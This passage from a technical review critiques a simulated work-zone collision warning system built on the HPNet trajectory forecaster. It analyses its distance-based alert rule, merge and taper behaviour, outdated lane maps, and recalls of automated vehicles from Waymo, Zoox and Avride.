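The system uses HPNet, a forecasting model that Tang, Kan and colleagues (2024) originally introduced for automated cars. For each vehicle, HPNet starts with six sets of numbers, one for each mode, and adds information about the vehicle's past motion and the lanes nearby. It then relates each mode to the other vehicles, to its own earlier forecasts and to the vehicle's other modes. A small network turns the result into six paths. A second pass corrects these paths and gives each a probability.

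HPNet's new feature is that it links each forecast to earlier ones. Without this link, a forecast can alternate between "turns left" and "goes straight" from one moment to the next. In tests on the Argoverse recordings, the link reduced the difference between successive forecasts by about a fifth, which should make an alarm switch on and off less often. A stable forecast can also be consistently wrong, but in one example from Tang and colleagues, where a car suddenly turns right, HPNet dropped the outdated predicted paths as quickly as a version without the link.

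Removing the link between vehicles raised the best mode's final error on Argoverse from 0.87 m to 1.08 m, while removing the link to earlier forecasts raised it only to 0.91 m.

HPNet can also make joint forecasts, in which mode 1 of every vehicle belongs to one future for the whole scene, mode 2 to another, and so on. During training, the software finds the future whose endpoints are closest to the actual ones across all vehicles, and corrects only the paths in that future.

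### Why the errors are so small

After training on the simulated work zone, the best of the six futures had an average displacement error of 0.13 m and a final error of 0.32 m. Zhao and co-authors compare these with HPNet's results on real traffic:

| Data | Average error (m) | Final error (m) | Best mode chosen for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated work zone | 0.13 | 0.32 | all vehicles together |
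| INTERACTION | 0.25 | 0.82 | all vehicles together |
| Argoverse | 0.76 | 1.10 | one vehicle |

All three rows are labeled as joint errors, but the Argoverse figures are for single vehicles, so only the INTERACTION row is a fair comparison.

The team attributes the smaller errors mainly to the simulated drivers, who follow a traffic model and vary much less than the diverse, unpredictable real drivers in the benchmarks. This explanation is very likely right. According to SUMO's *Car-Following-Models*, simulated drivers by default reconsider their speed at every time step, and the standard model sets a speed that always preserves a minimum gap to the car ahead. With steps of a tenth of a second, such drivers react almost instantly. The team adjusted the driver models to resemble observed behaviour but doesn't list the settings, so its drivers may be less perfect. They still follow formulas,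 which a network can learn much more easily than human habits.

The team also suggest that roadside sensors help because they have a clearer view than a car does. This explanation is doubtful because they trained HPNet on the simulator's exact positions, not on what the simulated sensors detected. They also don't explain how they split the scenes between training and validation. Neighbouring scenes from one simulation run can contain the same vehicles, so a random split would make the errors look smaller than they would be at a new site.

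Human drivers are harder to predict even in a simulator. Zhang, Ergan and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving in Road Construction Zones*, also linked SUMO and CARLA, but had 33 people drive through urban work zones with a steering wheel and pedals. For the cars they drove, the best of six modes had an average error of 1.09 m over 5 s and a final error of 2.12 m. For two other groups of drivers, the final errors were 2.5 m and 2.8 m. Part of the difference from 0.32 m comes from the longer horizon and the urban roads.

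The largest forecast errors are more informative than the averages. In one case, a driver stopped to look at the work zone. Another driver braked abruptly when a cone entered the road, and a third tried to overtake a vehicle that was hiding the work zone and crashed into it. Warning systems are meant for situations like these, but a traffic model whose drivers follow simple rules will produce few of them.

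#### Errors from real sensors

Most of the same team also installed sensors at a real work zone, a bridge repair in Lincoln, Nebraska, where two lanes narrowed to one. *Lessons Learned from the Real-World Deployment of Multi-Sensor Fusion* (Ahmad, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the installation, which used a lidar and a combined radar-camera unit. The team drove a minivan with precise satellite positioning past the sensors, and both tracked it in the correct lane. However, the radar-camera unit produced only sparse points, and the team had to align the lidar tracks with a satellite image by hand.

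The lidar track also lagged the satellite track by about 0.2 s, which Ahmad and colleagues attribute to a difference between clocks. If the system combined tracks from sensors whose clocks disagree, and only A's track were 0.2 s late, A would appear 5 m further back than it is, and the 10 m gap would look like 15 m. The team recommend satellite-synchronised clocks. They propose a warning system for the site but didn't test one.

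### The warning rule

For each pair of vehicles and each future time step, the software places the two bounding boxes at their forecast positions and headings. It measures the distances between the boxes' corners and midpoints, and keeps the smallest one, $d$. The score is

$$P=\exp\left(-\frac{d}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is a fixed length that determines how quickly the score falls with distance. The score is 1 when $d$ is zero and about 0.37 when $d$ equals $\lambda$. The system records a conflict if $d$ is below 7 m, and issues a warning if the score is also above 70%.

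Checking only a few points can distort small distances. If A's front bumper were 1 m inside the back of B, the nearest points would be 1 m apart, so the score would be the same as for a 1 m gap. This hardly matters with a 7 m threshold but would matter with a much smaller one.

#### The 70% test is another distance threshold

Zhao and co-authors call the score a conflict probability, but it depends only on distance. It exceeds 70% exactly when

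$$d<\lambda\ln\frac{1}{0.7}\approx0.357\,\lambda$$

The team give no value for $\lambda$, so one can't tell how close two vehicles must be to trigger a warning. The possibilities are very different:

| $\lambda$ (m) | Score at 7 m | Score at 1.6 m | Warning below (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 45% | 0.7 |
| 4.5 | 21% | 70% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 50% | 85% | 3.6 |
| 19.6 | 70% | 92% | 7.0 |
| 40 | 84% | 96% | 7.0 |

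The two thresholds coincide when $\lambda$ is about 19.6 m. If $\lambda$ is larger, every pair within 7 m passes the 70% test, so the test removes nothing. If it is smaller, the 70% test alone determines who gets a warning.

The team added the 70% test to avoid low-confidence alerts, but it can only make the distance limit stricter. A second test helps most when it uses information the first doesn't, such as the closing speed or the probabilities of the modes.

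Two cars with their front bumpers 6 m apart get the same score whether they are driving towards each other or reversing away. The team also argue that using boxes makes the score sensitive to direction, for example when two vehicles approach head-on or at an angle, but the boxes only capture which way each vehicle is facing, which changes where its corners are.

If the score were a true collision probability, the cost rule would justify a 70% threshold only if a false alarm were about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as bad as a missed collision. Hardly anyone would choose that weighting for a work zone. The 70% is better understood as a setting for how close an approach must be to trigger a warning.

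### What the rule does with A and B

If A and B hold their speeds and lanes, they come within 7 m of each other after 0.64 s. The lengthwise gap is then 6.8 m and the sideways gap is still 1.6 m. With a 3-second horizon, the system would have recorded a conflict earlier, when A was about 22 m behind B.

When the cars are side by side, they pass the 70% test for any $\lambda$ above about 4.5 m, so with a $\lambda$ that large the system warns whenever one car overtakes another in the ordinary way, given cars of this size and lanes of this width. Two cars with an empty lane between them are only 5.2 m apart when side by side, so the system would record a conflict for them too.

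Queues cause the same problem. SUMO's *Safety* gives the default minimum gap between vehicles as 2.5 m. Cars waiting 2.5 m apart count as conflicts, and they trigger warnings if $\lambda$ is above 7 m.

The rule also tends to warn earliest when there is least need. Suppose one car is closing on another in the same lane, the forecast assumes constant speeds, and the system warns at 7 m. The warning comes when the forecast first reaches that distance, so the lead time is the horizon plus the time needed to cover 7 m at the closing speed $u$:

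$$L=3+\frac{7}{u}$$

| Closing speed (m/s) | Lead time from the rule (s) | Lead time a driver needs (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| 25 | 3.3 | 3.4 |

The last column assumes a reaction time of 1.3 s and braking at 6 m/s², as before. A driver who is closing slowly gets far more time than needed, while one approaching a stationary queue at 25 m/s gets slightly too little, even with no sensor or radio delay.

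#### Mixing up the joint futures

The rule does not use the probability that HPNet assigns to each mode, so an unlikely future can raise an alarm as easily as a likely one. Zhao and co-authors describe scoring all combinations of predicted paths, which would mean 36 combinations for A and B. This could undo the advantage of a joint forecast, because it pairs paths from different futures. Suppose A slows and B merges ahead of it in one joint future, while in another A holds its speed and B merges behind. Combining A's path from the second with B's path from the first produces a collision that occurs in neither future.

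### The case for 7 m

The team chose 7 m because work zones often have narrow lanes, tapers push traffic together sideways, and there is little spare room. They argue that vehicles closer than this don't have enough space to manoeuvre safely, and that the distance between the vehicles' bodies matters more than the distance between their centres.

For two cars in the same lane, 7 m is a reasonable minimum and arguably a low one, since at 20 m/s it is a headway of only 0.35 s. The threshold would also catch the merged cars travelling 4 m apart at the same speed, which TTC and DRAC both miss. A wide margin is also useful with this kind of forecast because a network trained on simulated drivers who nearly always avoid contact will rarely predict contact. A rule that required the boxes to overlap would therefore rarely produce a warning.

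The argument is much weaker for cars in neighbouring lanes. Narrow lanes bring them closer together even when everyone is driving normally, and no lane is wide enough to keep them 7 m apart.

Separate lengthwise and sideways limits, like those Wu and colleagues use, would keep most of the benefit. With limits of 7 m lengthwise and 0.5 m sideways, A could overtake B without a warning. If B drifted toward A at 0.45 m/s, the sideways gap would shrink to 0.5 m after 2.4 s, about a second before contact. An accurate 3-second forecast made now would include that moment.

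### What a fuller test would report

Zhao and co-authors connected three map formats, two simulators and a forecasting model into a working system that starts with a road design and ends with an alert. They illustrate one alert, in which the system forecasts that an aggressive lane change will bring two vehicles close together and flags the danger. They don't report how many of the 5,000 scenes triggered a warning, how many warnings were false, how many conflicts the system missed or how much lead time the warnings gave. They acknowledge that the small range of scenarios and the simulated setting limit their results.

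A simulator is well suited to measuring lead time, false alarms and missed conflicts because it can run the same scene twice. In the second run, neither driver would react after the warning. If the vehicles collided, the warning was justified, and its lead time would be the time from the warning to the collision. If they didn't, it was a false alarm. Repeating this for scenes without a warning would reveal the missed conflicts.

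The test would also need drivers who make mistakes. SUMO can make them follow too closely, misjudge how hard others can brake, accept small gaps when merging or ignore particular vehicles. The researchers would have to change SUMO's collision settings too. By default, it counts any gap below the minimum as a collision and moves the following vehicle to the next stretch of road, which would appear in the data as an impossible jump.

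It would be worth running the same distance rule on constant-velocity forecasts, and a TTC threshold on HPNet's forecasts, to help tell whether a good result came from the network or the rule. The researchers should publish $\lambda$ and choose it on scenes they don't use for scoring.

Other warning studies report more of the information readers need. *HERMES* gives the share of conflicts detected at a fixed false-alarm rate, which makes methods easy to compare. When each method wrongly flagged 5% of safe sequences, the full model detected 95.7% of conflicts, an earlier version detected 81.6%, and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, detected 61.5%.

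Results should also cover different conditions. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Performance Tests of a Proof-of-Concept Work Zone Intrusion Alert System* (2025) gives results by weather and time of day for software that detects vehicles entering a closed area. On clear days, 0.2% of results were false alerts and 0.8% were missed alerts, but on rainy nights these rose to 2.6% and 5.1%. Detecting a vehicle already in the area is easier than forecasting a collision, so a forecasting system could well lose more accuracy in the rain.

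Kazemi Tameh, Kyong and colleagues (2026), in *User-Centered Smart Traffic Sign Development Implementation Study*, field-tested a portable radar device in six traffic settings in Minnesota. The device sounds an alarm and flashes lights at drivers who might endanger a flagger, a worker who directs traffic by hand. They report very few false alarms, and most of the drivers warned in the final test slowed down. But the combined tracks from that test include only eleven vehicles that triggered a warning, and many drivers slow down for a flagger anyway. Measuring the alarm's effect would require a comparison with similar drivers who got no warning.

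A short test can't show that false alarms are rare. Even if a system raised none in the five and a half hours that Zhao and co-authors simulated, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one every two hours. To show with 95% confidence that a work zone would get fewer than one false alarm a day, the system would have to run for about 72 hours of traffic without any.

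## Why tapers and merges defeat the criteria

A study abstract in *Tapers*, a page of research on work-zone safety, reports that most merging in a work zone happens along the taper and that crashes are more likely there than anywhere else in the zone. Warnings would therefore help drivers most along the taper, but the criteria are also least reliable there. Cars drift sideways slowly, drivers accept small gaps and watch each other to decide who goes first, and the map may still show a lane that cones have closed. Even an accurate forecast can fail to show the danger, because it may already include the braking that a warning is supposed to prompt.

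### Slow sideways motion

The length of a taper determines how fast it pushes cars sideways. For speeds of 45 mph or more, FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the American manual on road signs and markings, recommends a merging taper of at least

$$L=WS$$

where $L$ is the length in feet, $W$ is the width of the closing lane in feet and $S$ is the speed in miles per hour, usually the posted limit. The rule is still current, and Caltrans' *California MUTCD 2026 Edition* (2026) is an amended version of the same manual.

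A 12 ft lane at 55 mph needs 660 ft (201 m) of taper, which takes about 8.2 s to drive. A driver who follows the line of cones moves sideways at 0.45 m/s, or 1 mph. Lane width and speed don't change this figure, because the taper's length is always its width times $S$, the speed in mph. A four-second lane change averages 0.9 m/s sideways.

Whether a drifting B touches A depends on whether their sides meet before A gets past. The sideways speed above which they touch is

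$$v_{\text{crit}}=\frac{g_y\,u}{g_x+l_A+l_B}=\frac{1.6\times5}{10+5+5}=0.40\ \text{m/s}$$

where $u$ is the closing speed and $l_A$ and $l_B$ are the lengths of the cars. B drives at 20 m/s. If B follows a taper built for 45 mph, it drifts at 0.44 m/s and hits A. On a taper built for 55 mph, it drifts at 0.36 m/s and A gets past.

| B's sideways speed (m/s) | Sideways gap closes after (s) | What happens | Two-dimensional TTC (s) |
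|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 4.6 | A is already past | infinite |
| 0.45 | 3.6 | the sides touch | 3.6 |
| 0.60 | 2.7 | the sides touch | 2.7 |
| 1.00 | 1.6 | A runs into the back of B | 2.0 |

An error of 0.1 m/s in B's sideways speed can switch the TTC between 3.6 s and infinity, and errors of that size are easy to make. Suppose each measured sideways position has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the software fits a straight line to one second of positions measured ten times per second. The fitted speed then has a standard deviation of about 0.1 m/s. If B is really drifting at 0.45 m/s, about 30% of the estimates fall below 0.40 m/s, and in those cases the system predicts no collision. Fitting two seconds of positions cuts that share to about 8% but takes another second. The result also depends on A's speed, because A would get past B if it were 0.7 m/s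 faster.

The opposite error is just as easy to make. A car that sways 0.375 m to either side of the middle of its lane every five seconds reaches a peak sideways speed of 0.47 m/s, although it stays in its lane. A criterion that extends the car's motion at that moment in a straight line predicts contact with A after 3.4 s.

#### Less time than the TTC suggests

A TTC of 3.6 s leaves little time for a warning, even though A's driver needs only 1.7 s when B is directly ahead. Here the cars touch side to side, so A's driver can't avoid contact just by matching B's speed at the last moment. If the driver brakes, A has to drop back completely behind B before the sides meet. With a reaction time of 1.3 s and braking at 6 m/s², the warning has to come about 2.9 s before contact, only 0.65 s after B starts to drift. B has moved 0.29 m by then, which is within ordinary wandering.

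B's driver has an easier task, because a sideways deceleration of 0.8 m/s² is enough to stop the drift if the warning comes 1.6 s before contact. That is a good reason to warn B first, although B's driver must then slow down or find another gap before the lane ends.

A collision probability handles the uncertain sideways speed better than a single TTC does. With a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, an estimate of 0.35 m/s gives a 31% probability of contact and an estimate of 0.45 m/s gives 69%, assuming A holds its speed. The probability still changes a lot, but it doesn't jump between a collision and no collision.

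The position of the cones is even more useful, because it shows that B's lane is ending, so the system doesn't have to infer the merge from a few centimetres of drift. Longer tapers wouldn't help, since they would slow the drift further, and FHWA warns that long tapers encourage drivers to delay changing lanes.

### Small gaps are normal

Merging drivers accept gaps that would be alarming on an open road, so a threshold that works elsewhere may flag much of the traffic at a merge. *Lane-Aware Graph Attention Network for Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Expressway Merge Zones* (Laughter, 2026) reports figures on this from a forecasting network trained on American motorway recordings, adjusted with drone video of an expressway in Nanjing, and tested on a second section nearby. The test video shows 1,420 vehicles in free-flowing traffic over 6 minutes 40 seconds.

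| Horizon (s) | Average error (m) | Final error (m) | TTC below 1.5 s | DRAC above 3.4 m/s² | Two vehicles within 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.43 | 56.7% | 32.4% | 95.0% |
| 3 | 2.52 | 4.78 | 74.8% | 57.3% | 96.8% |
| 5 | 5.03 | 10.17 | 84.8% | 72.6% | 97.0% |

The last three columns describe the forecasts, not the recorded traffic. Laughter attributes the high TTC and DRAC rates to drivers who accept narrow gaps and whose speeds then diverge, rather than to errors in the model. This may be partly right, but the study doesn't test it. The obvious check would be to calculate the same rates from the vehicles' recorded positions, and the study doesn't report those rates.

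There are good reasons to doubt the explanation. The study counts a collision when two vehicles are within 2 m of each other. If the positions mark the centres of the vehicles, two cars that close would overlap in almost any arrangement, so a 95% collision rate can't describe real free-flowing traffic. It is also unclear whether the rate refers to individual forecasts or to whole scenes, where a single badly placed pair would be enough for the scene to count as a collision.

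Poor forecasts alone don't explain the collision rate either. The adjustment with drone video cut the average error at one second from 4.13 m to 0.87 m, but the collision rate only fell from 95.3% to 95.0%. If errors in predicted position had caused most of these collisions, the rate should have fallen much further. A fault in the calculation seems at least as likely a cause.

The TTC rate can include ordinary overtaking that breaks the limit, because the study's formula divides the lengthwise gap by the closing speed and the published definition doesn't require the vehicles to be in the same lane. Drivers overtake each other often on a five-lane road.

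This could also explain why the rate rises with the horizon. If two cars hold their speeds, the TTC falls below 1.5 s at some point within a horizon $H$ whenever

$$g_x<u\,(H+1.5)$$

At a closing speed of 5 m/s, a pair of vehicles breaches the limit within a one-second horizon if the initial gap is below 12.5 m, within three seconds if it is below 22.5 m, and within five if it is below 32.5 m. If the rate counts a breach at any moment in the horizon, a perfect forecast of harmless overtaking would break the limit more often at longer horizons.

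Real trajectories in the same data would probably break the limit often too, but for a reason that has little to do with danger. Running the same code on the recorded positions would be an easy way to check. If the recorded traffic broke the limit 55% of the time at one second, the limit would be useless at that site, whereas a rate of 5% would mean that most of the forecast conflicts were false.

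One remedy is two-dimensional TTC, which ignores ordinary overtaking. It can still raise a warning right after a merge, when A may briefly be only a few metres behind B. A system could wait to see whether the gap grows again. If A's driver eases off to 1 m/s below B's speed, a 4 m gap becomes 9 m after five seconds, whereas a driver who hasn't noticed how close B is will stay close. But B could brake during those five seconds.

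A designer could also set the threshold from recorded merges at the site, but if drivers there habitually merge tightly, tight merges would count as normal. The Delft team's learned criterion has the same problem.

### Drivers who negotiate

A's driver and B's driver each decide partly by watching the other. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions*, criticise the common assumption that one driver responds to traffic while the others don't respond. They accept this assumption for one car following another but not for merging. They argue that combining two models based on it doesn't solve the problem, because the result still leaves out what each driver expects the other to do and how the two communicate.

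In one model of how drivers interact, each driver has a plan for the next four seconds and a belief about where the other car will be, which the model represents as a series of bell curves. Drivers update their beliefs by watching how the other car moves. A driver keeps to the plan until the perceived risk passes a personal threshold, then looks for a safer plan close to the old one. For example, a driver who is already slowing to go behind the other car will usually slow a little more.

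The threshold produces recognisable driving styles. A driver with a low threshold gives way early, while one with a high threshold keeps going and benefits from the other driver's caution. In a simulation of two cars approaching a merge point, the model produced both aggressive and conservative merging. Siebinga and colleagues left a detailed comparison with human drivers for later work, so the simulation shows only that the mechanism is plausible.

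Separate forecasts leave out this interaction, as in the earlier example of two cars at a crossing. If A and B are each equally likely to go first or give way, multiplying their separate forecasts gives a 25% chance that both go. A joint forecast might give 2%, with another 2% for both hesitating and 48% for each outcome in which one car goes and the other gives way. If both going means a collision, and a missed collision is treated as ten times as bad as a false alarm, the warning threshold is 9% and only the separate forecasts would trigger a warning.

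The error shrinks as the outcome becomes clearer. If A goes first with probability $p$ and B with probability $1-p$, separate forecasts give

$$P(\text{both go})=p\,(1-p)$$

which is 16% when $p$ is 0.8 and 9% when it is 0.9. With a 9% threshold, the system would warn at the start of almost every merge and stop only when it was about 90% clear who would go first. Drivers would hear the alarm just when they were sorting things out normally.

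A joint forecast is the better estimate of what will happen, but the 2% probability that both drivers go is hard to learn from data. In 500 recorded merges like this one, both drivers would go in about ten, with a standard error of about three. The estimated probability would therefore be uncertain by about a third of its value, even if all 500 situations were identical, which they never are.

Small changes in speed could improve the forecast. If A's driver eases off at 1 m/s² for one second, A's speed drops by 1 m/s, which radar can measure. B's driver may take the slowing as an invitation to merge. A model that treats such a change as a signal between the drivers can raise the probability that A will give way before either car has moved much.

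### Maps that still show the closed lane

Many forecasting models use a lane map and favour paths that follow its lanes. If the map still shows B's lane as open, the most probable forecast has B driving straight through the cones. B's predicted path then stays parallel to A's, so the boxes never overlap, the two-dimensional TTC is infinite, and every criterion that uses the forecast can miss a collision.

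B can't keep going straight for long, because the side of the car is 0.8 m from the edge of the lane and a taper built for 45 mph closes that distance in 36 m. Going straight at 20 m/s, B would reach the cones 1.8 s after entering the taper. A constant-velocity forecast, which uses no map, also wrongly predicts that B will go straight.

The collision probability also falls. If an outdated map leads the model to assign a probability of 0.02 to moving over now and 0.98 to staying in the lane, the 10.1% from the earlier three-mode forecast drops to about 3%, and a system with a 9% threshold doesn't warn.

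The closest documented case is a recall of automated cars that drove into construction zones themselves. Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) it submitted to NHTSA in July. In six separate events on 11 and 19 April, Waymo vehicles in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into pre-planned motorway construction zones. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

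Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other motorway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first is an error in choosing what to do, and the second is a perception error. The report doesn't mention a wrong forecast of another vehicle, and it doesn't name an outdated map as a cause. The remedy included better recognition of construction zones, lower speeds where the software suspects one, and operational changes to identify planned zones in advance.

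It is still relevant to forecasting, because software that has no record of a lane closure can't predict that the car in that lane will merge. Waymo has also treated map versions as part of a safety defect before. The recall in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* covered both software and a map and ended with updates to both. Neither recall shows how often outdated maps make forecasts wrong.

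Road crews could publish the position of the cones, but they move the cones during a shift. A roadside unit could detect the cones directly and remove the closed lane from the map. It could also learn from traffic, because if ten cars in a row leave a lane at the same place, the eleventh probably will too. Until the system has a reliable layout, it should give "moves over" a minimum probability for every car in a lane that might be closed. That would cause some false alarms on open roads, so the rule should apply only near known or suspected roadworks.

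### Forecasts that assume somebody will yield

Most recorded merges end safely because a driver slows down, so a model trained on them learns to predict that a driver will slow down. If A's driver is looking at a phone, the system still predicts that A will brake, finds no collision and gives no warning.

In the joint forecast above, both drivers go in 2% of the futures, so the collision probability is 2%. But in another 48%, B merges ahead and avoids a collision only because A slows down. If A's driver doesn't react and B carries on, those futures also end in a collision, and the probability rises to 50%.

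A model that has only learned from ordinary traffic gives the wrong collision probability if the software simply fixes A's speed and predicts what B will do. In the recordings, drivers who hold their speed are mostly ones whom the other driver let through. B waits in 48 of every 50 futures in which A goes, so the model gives a collision probability of 4%. To find out what would happen if neither driver reacted, the software has to hold A's speed constant while keeping B's chance of merging ahead at 50%.

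Separate forecasts are therefore useful here, although they are a poor guide to what will probably happen. But a system that warned whenever a lack of reaction would lead to a collision would go off at half of these merges. What it needs is the probability of a collision if it gives no warning. With $q$ for the probability that A's driver hasn't noticed B, that is approximately

$$P_{\text{no warning}}=q\,P_{\text{no reaction}}+(1-q)\,P_{\text{normal}}$$

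where $P_{\text{no reaction}}$ is 50% and $P_{\text{normal}}$ is 2%. If $q$ is 5%, the result is 4.4%. If $q$ is 30%, it is 16.4%. At a 9% threshold, the system should warn A's driver when $q$ is above roughly 15%. The 50% is probably somewhat too high, since B's driver may notice that A isn't slowing and stop merging.

An onboard camera can help estimate $q$ by tracking where the driver is looking, but a roadside unit has to infer it from A's motion. If A hasn't started to slow by the distance at which most drivers who give way have, its driver either intends to go first or hasn't seen B. These cases need different warnings, and the unit may not be able to tell them apart in time.

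Some training methods would make the problem worse. Laughter designed a penalty for forecasts in which the TTC falls below 3 s and expects it to reduce the number of breaches, but left it switched off because it took too much computing. The penalty probably would reduce breaches, but it would do so whether or not the real vehicles were heading for a conflict. It makes sense for an automated car's own plan, which should be safe, but in a forecast of other people's driving it would hide some of the conflicts a warning system is meant to detect.

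### Crashes and recalls

Public documents show some forecasting errors in real traffic, but none at a taper. Most of these errors involve automated vehicles, whose operators own the fleets and have detailed records. Cases where a human driver should have been warned but wasn't are much harder to document.

#### The Xiaomi crash at a lane closure

On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier in a roadworks section of an expressway in Anhui province, China. Three students died (AFP, 2025). According to Xiaomi, construction had partly closed the road and traffic had to cross into the opposite carriageway (Shen, *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three*). The car was using an assisted-driving mode that controls speed and lane changes on motorways.

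According to Xiaomi's data, the car was travelling at 116 km/h when it warned of an obstacle. The driver took over within a second, and the car hit the barrier about three seconds later at 97 km/h (KrASIA, *Three dead in SU7 crash*). Fortune (2025) adds that the car had earlier issued alerts because the driver apparently wasn't holding the wheel.

A driver approaching a stationary obstacle at 116 km/h needs about 4.0 s to react and brake to a stop at 6 m/s², according to the lead-time formula. The reported times add up to at most four seconds, so even an alert driver would have had no time left to work out where the road went. The figures come from the manufacturer and are too coarse for a more exact comparison.

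These accounts describe a fixed obstacle and a late warning, which suggests a problem with detection or with the decision to warn. Nothing in them points to a wrong forecast of another vehicle. In September 2025, China's market regulator announced a recall of 116,887 SU7s. Yicai Global's *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks* describes defects in how the assisted-driving mode recognised, warned about and handled certain extreme situations. Those defects are consistent with the crash, but the recall doesn't establish what caused it.

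#### Two wrong forecasts

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, documented a forecasting error much more clearly. One of its empty robotaxis collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025, injuring no one. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), the company says its software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that a car would continue into the robotaxi's lane when the car had crept towards it from a driveway and then stopped. Zoox found that the problem occurred only above 40 mph (64 km/h) and recalled 270 vehicles.

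The robotaxi slowed and steered right because its software predicted that the other car would move forward, but the car stopped to let it pass, according to Carrier Management (2025). The software failed to predict that the driver would yield, which is the opposite of the error that hides a conflict at a merge. A car near the end of a closing lane may similarly creep forward to look for a gap and then wait. If the robotaxi's forecast had assigned a substantial probability to the other car stopping, the planner might have braked harder instead of steering around a movement that never happened.

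On 11 December 2023, a Waymo vehicle in Phoenix touched a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle, and a second Waymo vehicle touched the same pickup several minutes later. Both contacts were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) says that the software may have incorrectly predicted the pickup's motion. The recall covered 444 driving systems.

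The report doesn't give the predicted path. A vehicle that points one way and moves another could plausibly cause errors in any model that uses heading to predict motion, and the trailers in Behera and colleagues' study caused a related problem for two-dimensional TTC. Tow trucks and trailers also appear in work zones, but neither this collision nor the one in Las Vegas happened at a lane closure.

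#### Merging without yielding

The case most like A and B involves Avride, which runs automated cars in Texas with a human operator in the driver's seat. In May 2026, the American regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after reports of 16 crashes, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes videos of the cars changing lanes into vehicles beside them and failing to slow for vehicles entering their lane. It suggests the software may have been too assertive.

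Avride recalled 223 driving systems in August. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the company says that its software could merge without yielding to a vehicle in the next lane or leaving it enough room. The stated cause is that the software might carry out inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence". The software may have mispredicted where the other vehicle would go, failed to detect it, or planned the manoeuvre badly. The report isn't detailed enough to tell which.

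Avride's main remedy was to restrict sideways manoeuvres and block lane changes when the software identifies a potential conflict. The company also began adding a collision warning for the human operator, because the faulty manoeuvres could happen too suddenly for that person to intervene. The report doesn't specify the criterion that triggers the warning or how many seconds it gives the operator.
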